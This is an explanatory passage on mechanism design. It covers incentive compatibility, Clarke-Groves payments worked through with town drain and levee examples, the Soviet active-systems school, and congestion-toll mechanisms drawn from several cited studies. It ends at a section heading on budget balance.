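In 1977, Eric Maskin worked out when a planner can design a mechanism whose Nash equilibria produce every outcome the planner wants and no others. The planner's choices must be monotonic, which means that if the planner wants an outcome, and people's preferences then change without anyone ranking it lower against any alternative, the planner must still want it. With at least three people, monotonicity is also sufficient if no single person can veto an outcome that all the others rank first.

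A person can also report honestly and then not do the work. Suppose a day's digging on a drain costs a good digger $10 in effort and a poor digger $30. The digging raises the chance that the drain holds from 0.5 to 0.9, and that increase is worth $20 to the town. The town should therefore hire a good digger but not a poor one. However, it can't observe skill or effort, only whether the drain holds. If it offers a flat $15, a good digger can truthfully claim to be good, take the money and not dig.

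A $25 bonus if the drain holds would just compensate this digger for the effort of working, since working raises the expected bonus by 0.4 × $25 = $10. But a poor digger could claim to be good, stay in bed and still expect $12.50. To prevent both shirking and false claims, the town can pay $14 if the drain holds and charge the digger $16 if it fails. A good digger who works then gains $1 on average after accounting for effort, and anyone who takes the job and stays in bed loses $1 on average.

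For this reason, Myerson calls a plan incentive-compatible only if it is an equilibrium for everyone to be both honest and obedient. Economists call the problem of getting honest reports adverse selection and the problem of getting unseen effort moral hazard. A planner who solves each separately may still fail to deter someone from both lying and shirking, as in the example of the poor digger. The revelation principle extends to this case because the mediator can collect the reports, work out what each person would have done in the old equilibrium, and recommend that they do it.

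### Why payments help

An ordinary vote collects people's rankings and charges them nothing. Suppose that at least three outcomes can win such a vote and that people may rank them in any order. Gibbard (in 1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) proved that honest ranking can then be a dominant strategy for everyone only if one person is a dictator whose favourite always wins.

For example, nine households choose among three sites for a bridge. The site with the most votes wins, and ties go to the northern site. Four households favour the north, four the middle and one the south, with the middle as its second choice. If everyone votes honestly, the north wins the tie. The southern household does better by voting for the middle, which then wins by five votes to four. Another voting rule might remove the incentive to vote dishonestly in this case, but by the theorem, every rule without a dictator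 creates such an incentive in some case.

The theorem does not apply if there are only two options, or if people can have only certain rankings. Honest voting was safe in the first section's vote on levee heights because everyone liked a height less the further it was from their favourite. Payments also restrict rankings, because the outcome now includes the bill, and nobody would rather have the bridge and a bill of 50 than the same bridge and a bill of 40. The planner can also charge people for changing the decision. The payments that Clarke and Theodore Groves devised do this in a way that makes honesty a dominant strategy and the decision efficient.

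Dasgupta and colleagues consider people dividing fixed stocks of two or more goods, where each person cares only about their own share and wants more of every good. They allow a wide range of such preferences. If honesty is a dominant strategy and the division never leaves a mutually beneficial trade undone, one person is still a dictator. Preferring more money to less is therefore not enough to avoid a dictator. Avoiding one depends on utility being linear in money, so that the amount Ann would pay for the bridge stays the same whatever each person is billed.

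Even then, the planner's choice of rules is limited. Novikov cites a theorem by Kevin Roberts that applies when there are three or more possible decisions and people may value them in any way. If every decision can be chosen and honesty is a dominant strategy, the planner must choose the decision with the largest weighted sum of people's values. The planner may add a fixed amount to each decision's sum before comparing them. Efficiency is the case with equal weights, and the fixed amounts can represent the costs of the projects.

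### Two origins

Mechanism design grew out of a dispute about socialism. Economists could show that free markets allocate goods efficiently under certain conditions, but this did not rule out a command economy doing equally well. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that economists should compare institutions by how well they communicate knowledge scattered among many people. Hurwicz's definition of a mechanism in 1960 gave them a way to make this comparison. In 1972 he asked why people would communicate their knowledge truthfully, and introduced the term "incentive compatibility". Myerson calls this the pivotal moment. Hurwicz also proved that, in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism can simultaneously make honesty a dominant strategy, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and always exhaust the gains from trade.

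Vladimir Burkov began work on similar problems in Moscow in 1969. His theory of active systems dealt with an organization whose central office plans the work of units that know their own capacities better than it does. Novikov, who belongs to this school, reports that Soviet and Western researchers did not cite each other in the early years, even though several Western economists were analysing Soviet targets and bonuses. In the 1980s, Burkov's institute and a group in Kazakhstan introduced planning rules of this kind at metal-producing enterprises.

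The Soviet school usually judged a rule by the worst result it could give, while Western Bayesian theory used the average result. From the start, the Soviet school also considered what people do after they report. *Mechanisms of Organizational Behavior Control* (Burkov, Goubko and colleagues, 2013) calls mechanisms "correct" if they deal with both employees who distort information and employees who do not carry out their plans.

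Burkov's central idea, the fair play principle, predates the revelation principle by a few years. From a menu that a unit's own report cannot change, the office gives the unit the plan that would suit it best if its report were true. Burkov and Enaleev proved in 1985 that honesty is a dominant strategy exactly when such menus exist. This result gives a quick check of the two bridge rules. When the price is fixed at 50 and Ben's figure is high enough, Ann's options are to pay 50 and get the bridge or pay nothing and go without it, and she cannot change them. Under the proportional bill, her figure changes the price on her menu, so she has a reason to understate that figure.

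## Clarke and Groves payments for public projects

The fixed price of 50 made it safe for Ann and Ben to be honest, but led the town to reject a bridge worth building. Clarke and Groves avoid this by making each person's payment depend on how the decision affects everyone else.

Suppose three neighbours, Dan, Eve and Flo, are considering a drain that costs 300. If the town builds it, each of them will pay 100. The drain is worth 60 to Dan, 70 to Eve and 250 to Flo, so their values net of their shares are −40, −30 and +150. These add up to 80, so the town should build it.

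A majority vote would reject the drain by two to one. Adding up stated values would give people the same reason to exaggerate as the fixed charge for the levee did. Dan could state −200 to block the drain, and Flo could state 1,000 to get it approved.

### Making the total each person's own goal

Groves's remedy for the exaggeration works as follows.

1. Each person reports a net value, and the town builds if the reports add up to more than zero.
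2. If the town builds, it pays each person the total that the other two reported. When that total is negative, the person pays it to the town instead.
3. If the town does not build, no money changes hands.

With honest reports, the town builds and the three end up as follows.

| | Own net value | Payment from the town | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | −40 | −30 + 150 = 120 | 80 |
| Eve | −30 | −40 + 150 = 110 | 80 |
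| Flo | +150 | −40 − 30 = −70 | 80 |

Everyone gains 80, the project's total net benefit. Dan would have opposed the drain, but now he wants it exactly when his own net value plus the others' reports exceeds zero. If he reports honestly, the town builds in exactly those cases, even if the others lie. For example, if Flo reported 20, building would give Dan −40 − 30 + 20 = −50, and the town would not build if he reported honestly.

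Green and Laffont (1977) study this simple version in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*. Spiegel's *Clarke-Groves mechanisms for optimal provision of public goods* gives an equivalent rule, under which each person pays the whole cost minus what the others say the project is worth to them. Flo then pays 300 − 130 = 170, her share of 100 plus the 70 in the table.

The same argument works for any list of possible decisions. Let *V*₋ᵢ(*d*) be the total value that everyone except person *i* reports for decision *d*. A Groves mechanism chooses the decision with the highest reported total and sends person *i* the bill

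*p*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ(*r*₋ᵢ) − *V*₋ᵢ(*d*),

where *h*ᵢ is any amount that person *i*'s own report cannot affect. The person's utility is therefore

*v*ᵢ(*d*, θᵢ) + *V*₋ᵢ(*d*) − *h*ᵢ(*r*₋ᵢ).

The town chooses *d* to maximize *v*ᵢ(*d*, *r*ᵢ) + *V*₋ᵢ(*d*). If the person reports the truth, so that *r*ᵢ = θᵢ, the town maximizes the first two terms of that person's utility. The third term is fixed, so no other choice of *d* would make the person better off. Holmström (1979) explains in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* that the payments make each individual's objective coincide with the group's.

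### Clarke's adjustment

In the simple version, the adjustment term *h*ᵢ is zero, and the town has to pay out 120 + 110 − 70 = 160 on top of the cost of the drain. With *n* people, it pays out *n* − 1 times the project's net benefit. The adjustment term lets the town recover this money.

Clarke's choice for *h*ᵢ is the highest total the others could have reached if the town had ignored person *i*. The bill then becomes

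*p*ᵢ = (the others' best total without *i*) − (their total under the actual decision).

This is the Clarke payment. It cannot be negative, since no decision gives the others more than their best total. It is zero for anyone whose report leaves the decision unchanged. A person whose report changes the decision is called pivotal.

| | Others' total if the town builds | Others' best total | Clarke payment | Gain after payment |
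|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 120 | 120 | 0 | −40 |
| Eve | 110 | 110 | 0 | −30 |
| Flo | −70 | 0 | 70 | 80 |

Without Flo, the town would not build, and Dan and Eve would avoid a combined loss of 70. Flo is pivotal and pays 70 in addition to her share of 100. The town can't give the 70 to Dan and Eve, because they would then have a reason to make it larger.

Dan and Eve still lose 40 and 30. In *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, Tideman and Tullock (1976) argue that compensating them for the losses they report, though it may seem fair, would reward exaggeration. Dan could report any loss below 120 without stopping the drain, and collect that amount.

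The town can split the cost differently, as long as it sets the shares before collecting the reports. Shares of 47, 55 and 198 would leave Dan, Eve and Flo with net values of 13, 15 and 52. The total is still 80, but now nobody loses and nobody is pivotal. But to find such shares, the town needs a good idea of what the drain is worth to each person. Tideman and Tullock suggest hiring an official to set the shares and docking the official's pay when Clarke payments are high. The official may use statistical estimates but not people's answers to earlier questions, because people would then distort their answers to lower their future shares.

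### What a false report costs

Suppose Dan reports −200. The reports now add up to −80, so the town does not build. The others would have gained 120 from the drain, so Dan must pay 120. He avoids a loss of 40, but ends up 80 worse off than if he had told the truth.

A smaller lie would not help him, because any report above −120 fails to stop the drain and leaves his Clarke payment at zero. Any report below −120 stops the drain but makes him pay 120. He would want to pay that only if the drain harmed him by more than 120, and then his honest report would stop it.

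Flo cannot gain by overstating either. Any report above 70 gets the drain built, and she pays 70 whether she says 150 or 1,000. Overstating could hurt her if her net value were only 50. The true total would then be −20, and an honest report would stop the project. If she claimed 150, the town would build the drain, and she would pay 70 for something worth 50 to her. If she understated her actual net value of 150 by reporting less than 70, the town would not build the drain, and she would miss a gain of 80.

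In effect, each person can either accept the decision that the others' reports would produce and pay nothing, or change it and pay the others' net loss. Tideman and Tullock call this an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". The arrangement also passes Burkov's test for honest reporting, because no one's report can change the options and payments they themselves face.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, raise two practical objections. The first is that people may have to pay for a project that does not happen. If the drain would really harm Dan by 150, his honest report stops it and he owes 120. He is better off than if the town had built it, but he may still find the bill outrageous. The second is that people need time or experience to see that honesty is the best strategy.

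### Choosing how much to build

Clarke payments also work when the town must decide how much to build. The five households in the first section valued the second metre of levee at 110 in total, more than its cost of 100, but voted for only one metre. Each household's share of the cost was 20 per metre.

Without household A, the others would choose one metre. Their values for that metre, minus their shares of the cost, are 20, 10, −5 and −15, a total of 10. For the second metre, the figures are 15, −5, −12 and −18, a total of −20. By raising the levee to two metres, A costs the others 20, so it pays 20 on top of its cost share of 40. Similarly, B pays 5 on top of its 40. C, D and E are not pivotal. The town builds the efficient two metres.

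Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, derived such bills differently, using a fixed and a variable charge. A's fixed charge is its assigned price of 20 for the one metre that the town would build if A simply accepted that price. Its variable charge is the cost of the second metre minus what that metre is worth to the others, which is 100 − 60 = 40. The total is again 60. Tideman and Tullock report that Clarke's papers had made very little impact by 1976, which they blame on a counterintuitive idea and a difficult writing style.

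The incentive to report carefully weakens as the group grows. *Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* describes three friends planning a party who would ideally invite 20, 40 and 60 people. Each friend's loss in dollars is half the square of the difference between their ideal number and the number invited. The efficient number is 40, and the friends who wanted 20 and 60 each pay $100. If the friend who wanted 20 had stayed silent, the others would have invited 50 people and this friend's loss would have been $250 greater, so speaking up left the friend $150 better off after the payment.

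If 21 people plan the party, seven of each kind, one person who wants 20 guests can lower the number only from 41 to 40 by reporting. This person pays $10 and is $10.50 better off for having reported. In a large city, both the payments and the gains are tiny. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, but Tideman and Tullock concede that people have little reason to vote at all, or to work out what they want before voting.

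### Auctions, tolls and a polluted river

Ten years before Clarke's paper, Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed selling to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 90, 70 and 40, and bid those amounts. The first wins and pays 70. Without that bidder, the painting would have gone to the one who valued it at 70, so the price equals the value the others lose because the winner took part. The winner could not have lowered the price by bidding less, and would have risked losing the painting. The losing bidders do not change who gets the painting, so they pay nothing.

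Like the Clarke payment, the Pigouvian toll charges people for the harm they cause others, but to set it the authority must already know what an hour is worth to drivers. With a Clarke payment, the authority gets this kind of information by asking the people affected. It still needs engineering facts from elsewhere, such as what a drain costs or how quickly traffic slows as a road fills.

Sinn (1993), in *Pigou and Clarke join hands*, combines a Pigouvian tax with Clarke payments for a river where treatment plants upstream discharge waste and waterworks downstream have to clean the water. A tax on waste makes the plants reduce it where that is cheapest, but the authority still has to find out how clean the river should be. The waterworks all draw the same water, so its quality is a public good, and they have the usual reasons to misstate what it is worth to them.

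Suppose that when the plants discharge *y* tonnes a day, another tonne is worth 120 − *y* dollars to them. If nobody stops them, they discharge 120 tonnes a day. Another tonne costs the north waterworks 0.75*y* dollars and the south waterworks 0.25*y*, or *y* in total. The efficient amount is therefore 60 tonnes a day, where the value of another tonne equals its cost (120 − *y* = *y*), and the right tax is $60 a tonne. The authority can discover this as follows.

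1. It gives each plant a free allowance of waste, and assigns each waterworks a share of the plants' clean-up costs, here one half. It announces these before it asks any questions.
2. It asks the plants what discharging waste is worth to them and the waterworks what pollution costs them. From the answers it calculates the 60 tonnes and the $60 tax.
3. Each plant pays $60 for every tonne above its allowance, or receives $60 for every tonne below it.
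4. Reducing waste from 120 tonnes to 60 costs the plants $1,800, so each waterworks pays $900.
5. Each waterworks also makes a Clarke payment. If the authority charged the north waterworks its share but ignored its losses from pollution, it would choose 80 tonnes. The north's report brings this down to 60, at a net cost of $150 to everyone else, so the north pays $150. Without the south's report the authority would choose 48 tonnes, and by the same reasoning the south pays $90.

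A plant that understates the value of discharging has to give up discharges worth more to it than $60 a tonne. If it overstates the value, it pays $60 a tonne for discharges worth less than that. This reasoning assumes that the plant is too small to affect the tax, and Sinn accepts that the scheme is less attractive when there are only a few polluters. For the waterworks, honesty is a dominant strategy without this assumption, even when there are only two of them.

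### Why no other payments will do

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that when people may value the possible decisions in any way, only Groves mechanisms make honesty a dominant strategy and the decision efficient. A town that disliked these bills would therefore have to choose another Groves mechanism to keep both properties.

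To see why, suppose Dan and Eve report −40 and −30 for the drain. Every report from Flo that gets the drain built must lead to the same bill, or she would choose the one with the lowest bill. The same is true of every report that stops it. So Flo faces one bill if the town builds the drain and another if it does not.

The town should build exactly when Flo's net value is above 70, so the two bills must differ by 70. If they differed by 60 and her net value were 65, she would overstate it to get the drain, even though the drain would cost more than it was worth. If they differed by 80 and her net value were 75, she would understate it and stop a drain that was worth building. The town's only remaining freedom is to raise or lower both bills by the same amount, the adjustment term *h*ᵢ, which can depend on what Dan and Eve report.

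This argument requires that Flo's net value could be very close to 70. If the town knew that her net value was either 20 or 150, any payment difference between 20 and 150 would keep her honest. Holmström showed that the theorem holds if any possible valuation can change smoothly into any other without passing through an impossible one. This condition is met whenever every weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible.

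The town might know, for example, that each extra metre of levee is worth less to a household than the one before. That knowledge rules out many valuations, but Groves payments are still the only ones that work. Holmström regards this as a negative result because Groves payments have drawbacks, notably that they need not add up to zero. If the planner settles for Bayesian incentive compatibility, then under suitable independence assumptions the payments have to match Groves payments only on average.

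### When a dollar matters more to some people

The derivations assume that a decision is worth the same amount of money to a person however much they have already paid. Tideman and Tullock consider the error from this assumption slight in practice, since Clarke payments are usually small, but they show how it can cause a problem when there are three options. A voter would pay $22 to have B instead of C, and $32 to have A instead of B. After paying $22 for B, the voter is poorer and would pay only $28 more for A. A is therefore worth $50 more than C, rather than the $54 obtained by adding $22 and $32, so no single set of values for the three options can match all three differences.

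Asking about each pair of options separately does not solve the problem. Suppose a second voter has the opposite preferences and would pay $31 for B over A, $21 for C over B and $51 for C over A. Then A beats B by $1, B beats C by $1, and C beats A by $1, so there is no winner.

The error is substantial for a poor person with a large stake. Rosa lives on $200 a week, and a project would close the path she takes to work. Suppose this would hurt her as much as losing three quarters of her money, and that she judges gains and losses by the proportion by which her money changes. To stop the project, she would pay up to $150 a week, leaving her $50. To accept it willingly, she would need four times her current income, or $800 a week, so the compensation would have to be $600 a week.

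If the project is worth $300 a week to everyone else, the decision depends on which figure the town uses. Under Clarke's rule the others' wishes prevail unless Rosa pays to change the outcome, so she honestly reports −150 and the path closes. If she had a right to the path and the others had to buy it from her, the path would stay open. If her utility were linear in money, the two figures would be equal, and her rights would affect who paid but not the town's decision. With this income effect, honesty is still Rosa's best strategy in a yes-or-no choice, but there is no longer a single total value for judging whether the project is efficient.

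Someone with $2,000 a week facing the same proportional loss would report −1,500, keep the path open, and pay $300. The rule gives this person more influence than Rosa because they have more money, not because the loss would hurt them more.

Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate the unfairness with a project that slightly benefits two rich people and significantly hurts 99 poor ones. Because of the difference in wealth, the rich value it at +100 each and the poor at −1 each. The total is 101, so the project goes ahead. The total would still be positive with only one of the rich people, so neither is pivotal and neither makes a Clarke payment.

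Defenders of the rule can reply that Tideman and Tullock claim only that it works well "subject to any given distribution of wealth", which leaves the government to correct that distribution by other means. This does not help the 99 if the government does not do so.

The town could address this more directly by building compensation into the preset shares. If the project goes ahead, it could charge each rich person $99 and pay each poor person $2. Everyone would then gain $1, and nobody would have a new reason to lie. Sinn makes a similar point about the river, where the authority can set the plants' free allowances based on equity. But the town must set these sums without using the reports, so it needs some other way to tell who will be hurt and by how much.

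Tideman and Tullock also consider a proposal to tear down someone's house to make a park. If the others' gains exceed the loss the owner reports, the owner loses the house. They answer that majority rule can also confiscate property, and that a constitution could require such proposals to include reasonable compensation.

The town could instead give more weight to poor people's dollars. If it took the weights from tax records and scaled the payments to match, honesty would remain a dominant strategy. With each poor person's dollar counting three times, the project's total becomes 200 − 297 = −97, and the town rejects it. But rejecting the project also gives up the chance to make everyone $1 better off, so weighting makes most sense when the town cannot arrange compensation.

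## Tolls when only drivers know what their time is worth

To set a Pigouvian toll, an authority has to know what drivers' time is worth. *Congestion Pricing* (Heller, Johnen and Schmitz, 2019) instead treats access to the road as a mechanism design problem. Drivers report their value of time, and the authority decides who may use the road and charges each driver a Clarke payment.

Heller and colleagues cite estimates of what commuters' time is worth, based on their choice of highway, that average $30 an hour and range from $7 to $65. Much of the variation is unrelated to anything an authority can observe, and the same person may be in a hurry one day and not the next.

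### Why one toll does not suit every morning

In the two-driver example, a trip is worth the driver's value of time multiplied by (4 minus the number of cars). This fits a road that takes one hour with one car and two hours with two, if a trip that took no time would be worth four hours of the driver's time. Staying at home is worth nothing.

On Monday an hour is worth $12 to one driver, Gwen, and $10 to the other, Hal. If both travel, their trips are worth $24 + $20 = $44. If Gwen travels alone, her trip is worth $36. So they should share the road, but Hal will travel only if the toll is at most $20.

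On Tuesday Gwen is late for a flight, and an hour is worth $40 to her and $12 to Hal. Her trip is worth $120 if she has the road to herself. If both drive, her trip is worth $80 and his is worth $24, for a total of only $104. Hal should therefore stay at home, but he will only if the toll is at least $24.

No fixed toll is efficient on both days. At a toll of $22, Hal stays home on Monday, which loses $8, and drives on Tuesday, which loses $16. Knowing exactly how often each value occurs would not help the authority, because with only a few drivers the efficient number of cars depends on who turns up.

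To find that number, the authority ranks drivers by value of time and adds them to the road one by one. It stops when the next driver's trip would be worth less than the total loss from slowing everyone already there. This ranking assumes that people who value their time more also value the trip more. Heller and colleagues defend the assumption for commuters, who lose wages in traffic. It fits less well for a low-paid worker on the way to hospital. Clarke payments could still handle such a case if drivers reported the value of the trip and the value of time separately, but the authority could no longer rank them by a single number.

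### What each driver pays

The bill for a driver who travels has two parts. One is the loss to drivers who would travel in any case and whose trips are now slower. The other is the loss to drivers who would have travelled but now have to stay at home. Let *k* be the number of cars when the authority counts driver *i*'s report, *k*₋ᵢ the number when it leaves driver *i* out, and *v*(θⱼ, *k*) the value of driver *j*'s trip among *k* cars. Then

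*p*ᵢ = Σ [*v*(θⱼ, *k*₋ᵢ) − *v*(θⱼ, *k*)] + Σ *v*(θⱼ, *k*₋ᵢ),

where the first sum covers the drivers who stay on the road and the second covers those who leave it. Drivers who do not get to use the road pay nothing.

Suppose Hal reports $10. His trip is worth $30 if Gwen stays at home and $20 if she shares the road. If Gwen's value is θ dollars, sharing is worth 2θ + 20 in total, which exceeds the 30 from Hal driving alone when θ is above 5. Gwen driving alone is worth 3θ, which exceeds 2θ + 20 when θ is above 20.

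| Gwen reports | Who travels | Hal's loss from slower travel | Hal's loss from staying at home | Gwen pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Hal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 20 | Both | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Above 20 | Gwen | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Hal's report sets the prices and the cutoffs between rows, so Gwen's report only selects a row. The next table shows her gain from each row, after payment, if her true value were 12 or 25.

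| Gwen's true value | Stay at home | Share the road | Have the road alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 24 − 10 = 14 | 36 − 30 = 6 |
| 25 | 0 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 75 − 30 = 45 |

If her time is worth 12, she does best by sharing the road, and if it is worth 25, she does best by having the road to herself. In both cases she gets the better option by reporting honestly.

When Gwen and Hal share the road and value their time at 12 and 10, Hal pays $12, the cost he imposes on Gwen. The driver with the lower value of time therefore pays more. A driver's bill can also fall when the other driver's time becomes more valuable. If Hal's value were 16 instead of 10, Gwen could no longer get the road to herself by reporting 25. She would pay $16 to share it instead of $30 to have it alone.

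With more drivers, the first part of the bill can be negative. Suppose three other people each value an hour at $10, and a trip is worth the driver's value of an hour multiplied by (6 minus the number of cars). Without Gwen, all three drive, and each trip is worth $30. If Gwen values an hour at $25, it is efficient for her and only one of the others to drive. The two who stay home lose $60 between them, but the one who still drives gains $10 from a faster trip, so Gwen pays $50. Her full menu is as follows.

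| Gwen's value of time | Her trip takes | She pays |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | No trip | $0 |
| 10 to 20 | 3 hours | $30 |
| 20 to 40 | 2 hours | $50 |
| Above 40 | 1 hour | $90 |

An ordinary toll buys only access to the road. Drivers choosing from this menu also pay for speed, which the authority provides by keeping other cars off. If the alternative is a second road that also gets congested, drivers on the slower road may have to pay too, because their reports can affect how many other cars use it.

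Heller and colleagues suggest that drivers could report the value of their time through a phone app a few minutes before they set out, much as bidders on eBay enter the most they would pay and let the system bid for them. The phone's location would confirm which road they took. Because people might misunderstand a complicated price schedule, they suggest offering a choice of fast, normal and slow instead. For people who dislike prices that change daily, the authority could sell a season ticket priced at their expected total payments. It would then have to treat the holder's value of time as constant, which would waste some of the information the mechanism was meant to collect. On a real network, the authority would also have to compute the efficient set of trips, for which there is no simple formula.

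### When a single toll is enough

Individual prices become less necessary as the number of drivers grows. Heller and colleagues assume that the road's capacity grows with the population, so each car adds less delay as the population increases. In the limit, the efficient share of people on the road no longer depends on who turns up, and a single toll achieves it.

For example, suppose a very large population has values of time spread evenly from zero to $36 an hour. A trip on an empty road is worth 45 minutes of the driver's time, and if a share *q* of the population travels, each driver is delayed by 60*q* minutes. Without a toll, people keep joining until three quarters of the population is on the road, where the 45-minute delay cancels the trip's entire value for everyone.

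The efficient share is one third, made up of everyone whose time is worth more than $24 an hour. They face a delay of 20 minutes, so the trip is worth 25 minutes to them. For someone whose time is worth exactly $24 an hour, that is $10, so the right toll is $10. This is also the external cost of a trip, because an extra car causes 20 minutes of delay in total to people who value an hour at $30 on average.

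The authority can post this toll without asking drivers what their time is worth, but it must know how values of time are distributed in the population to calculate the toll. The individual payments do not require this knowledge. If the whole distribution shifts unpredictably from day to day, a fixed toll will usually be wrong, however many drivers there are.

Heller and colleagues tested both problems in a simulation. For each number of drivers, they drew 10,000 sets of values of time from a distribution with a median of $21.46 an hour, based on estimates for Californian commuters. They compared the efficient outcome with what drivers would do under three fixed tolls: the toll that is right in the limit of many drivers, one 20% lower and one 20% higher. Only the loss from the first toll disappeared as the number of drivers grew. With very few drivers, the low toll did better than the first,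 which sometimes left the road empty because nobody was willing to pay it.

The limit toll in the simulation was $186, with about 40% of people travelling. That figure is not a forecast for any real road, because the simulation valued a trip on an empty road at 14 hours of the driver's time. The relative losses are more informative. With these parameters and very many drivers, a toll 20% too low would lose about 2.6% of the greatest possible gain, and a toll 20% too high about 1.9%. Asking every driver what their time is worth would therefore add little on a busy motorway where the authority has decent estimates. It could matter more where the estimates are poor or users are few. Heller and colleagues suggest that shipping and air travel often have few users.

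### Asking for a time slot

A driver may find it easier to choose from a short list than to state an exact figure. In *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model*, Sakai and Kawase (2026) work out how much honesty and efficiency are lost with such a list. In their model, the drivers' private information is their preferred arrival time, not what an hour is worth to them. An operator controls when each vehicle passes a bottleneck, as it might on a lane reserved for automated vehicles.

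1. The operator divides the day into slots of equal width, and each driver picks one.
2. It treats everyone in a slot as wanting to arrive at the slot's midpoint, and schedules the vehicles to minimize the total cost of arriving early or late. Vehicles in earlier slots go first.
3. It draws lots for the order within each slot.
4. Each driver pays a toll that depends on when they pass. The toll equals what an extra place at that moment would save the other drivers.

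Drivers who want to arrive near the edge of a slot may gain by choosing the neighbouring one. Sakai and Kawase prove that, under certain conditions, the largest possible gain from lying shrinks at least as fast as the square of the slot width, so halving the width cuts the upper bound on that gain to a quarter.

For a driver who wants to arrive exactly at a slot's midpoint, the toll makes all the passing times assigned to that slot equally attractive, because better times cost correspondingly more. For a driver who wants to arrive a few minutes from the midpoint, the toll slightly over- or undercorrects for the difference in timing. Narrower slots reduce both the error per minute and the number of minutes over which it accumulates.

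In the main simulation, 720 drivers wanted to pass the bottleneck within six hours, but it needed eight hours to serve them. The table shows how much higher the total cost of bad timing is than with exact reports, if drivers choose their slots honestly.

| Slot width | Increase in the cost of bad timing |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.25% |
| 12 minutes | 1.0% |
| 15 minutes | 1.5% |
| 30 minutes | 6.1% |

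With slots of up to 15 minutes, the largest possible gain from lying was less than 1% of the average driver's cost, including the toll. With slots of up to 6 minutes, it was less than 0.1%. When the simulated drivers lied whenever they could gain from it, fewer than 4% chose a false slot, and the loss of efficiency still fell in proportion to the square of the slot width as slots got narrower.

These results depend on the toll. Without it, some drivers can gain substantially by lying about their preferred times, however narrow the slots are. Suppose those times are spread evenly from 9:00 to 15:00, and being early is as bad as being late. The operator has to spread six hours of demand over eight, from 8:00 to 16:00, so it moves everyone a third further from noon than they would like. A driver who wants to pass at 10:00 gets 9:20, but could get 10:00 by asking for 10:30. The toll removes the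 incentive to lie by making 10:00 more expensive than 9:20. In Vickrey's bottleneck model, the toll was meant to prevent a queue, but here the operator already does that by controlling when vehicles pass, and the toll is needed to make drivers report honestly.

The mechanism still requires a good deal of the operator and the drivers:

- The operator must be able to enforce the passing times, and must know what it costs drivers to be early or late.
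- Drivers can differ only in when they want to arrive. An hour's delay costs the same to someone catching a flight as to someone out shopping.
- Each driver must be too small to affect the toll. Sakai and Kawase note that exact honesty with a limited number of drivers would require individual Clarke payments, although the difference was negligible in their simulations with 10 to 60 vehicles per slot.
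- The bottleneck must be full throughout the period.
- The cost of each further minute of bad timing must rise with the time already lost. The proofs therefore do not cover the constant $10 and $40 an hour used earlier for the bridge.

The proof about lying also requires peak demand to be less than twice the bottleneck's capacity. The main simulation broke this condition and the gain from lying still fell at the same rate, so the result may hold even where the proof doesn't apply.

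### Adjusting tolls to the traffic

An authority might adjust tolls based on observed traffic instead of asking drivers what their time is worth. William Sandholm showed that, if everyone values time equally, a toll that always equals the current external cost leads drivers to the efficient pattern as they gradually adjust their routes. When values of time differ, the external cost also depends on how much the drivers on each road value their time, which a traffic counter can't measure because it only counts cars.

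Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, proposes a way around this. The authority calculates the efficient pattern, then sets each road's toll from the current number of cars, assuming the mix of drivers on the road is already the efficient one. The tolls are wrong at first but become correct as drivers settle into the efficient pattern.

Fujishima's example has two identical roads and two equal groups of drivers. In round figures, let an hour be worth $10 to one group and $30 to the other, and let a road take *x* hours when a share *x* of all drivers use it. Without tolls, traffic splits evenly, each trip takes half an hour, and the average time cost of a trip is $10. In the efficient pattern, one road is slower and has a lower toll than the other.

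| | Slow road | Fast road |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers whose hour is worth $10 | All | None |
| Drivers whose hour is worth $30 | One sixth | Five sixths |
| Travel time | 35 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Toll | $7.50 | $12.50 |

The average cost of the time spent travelling falls to about $9.58, a saving of roughly 4%.

An authority that could see exactly who was on each road might still fail to produce this pattern. If both roads start with the same number of cars and the same mix of drivers, the current external cost is $10 on each, so the tolls are equal and nobody has a reason to switch. Fujishima's tolls would be $6.43 and $15, because the authority assumes that drivers on the second road value their time more. The difference in tolls starts to sort the drivers. However, even under the better-informed authority, a slight imbalance in the mix could be enough to move traffic away from the even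 split.

Fujishima assumes that the authority knows each group's size and value of time, which it might estimate from wage data. The proof that traffic always reaches the efficient pattern covers only two groups and two separate roads, with delay proportional to traffic. It also assumes that everyone travels and that drivers change routes gradually, with each group moving towards the routes that cost it less than the group's average cost.

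Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences*, go further and set tolls without knowing anyone's value of time or even where people are going. After each period, such as a day, the authority changes the toll on every road according to the rule

new toll = old toll + γ × (number of cars − capacity),

and sets it to zero if the result is negative. The constant γ controls how fast tolls change. At a tenth of a cent per car, a road with a capacity of 1,000 that carried 1,200 cars would cost 20 cents more the next day.

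They compare the total cost to drivers with what an authority that knew everything could have achieved, and prove that the extra cost grows at most with the square root of the number of days. If the number of days quadruples, the limit on the total extra cost doubles, so the limit on the daily average halves. The same kind of limit applies to the number of cars above capacity. They also prove that no method can guarantee slower growth in the extra cost.

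In simulations on the Sioux Falls road network, different groups of drivers valued their time at averages of $5 to $100 an hour. Over long periods, the tolling rule did better than fixed tolls, even those based on each group's true average. A cruder version that moved tolls up or down by ten cents a day did almost as well, though traffic exceeded capacity by about 8%.

The guarantee assumes that each day's trips and values of time are independent draws from the same distribution, and that drivers take the cheapest option available that day. It also assumes that a road's travel time stays constant until the road is full, so the authority only has to keep each road within its capacity. It can do this without knowing values of time, because the toll rises until only the drivers willing to pay it remain. On the road that Gwen and Hal share, every car slows the others, so the efficient number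 of cars depends on what the drivers' time is worth. To use this rule there, an authority would first have to choose a target number of cars, and any fixed target would be wrong on either Monday or Tuesday.

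## Balancing the budget

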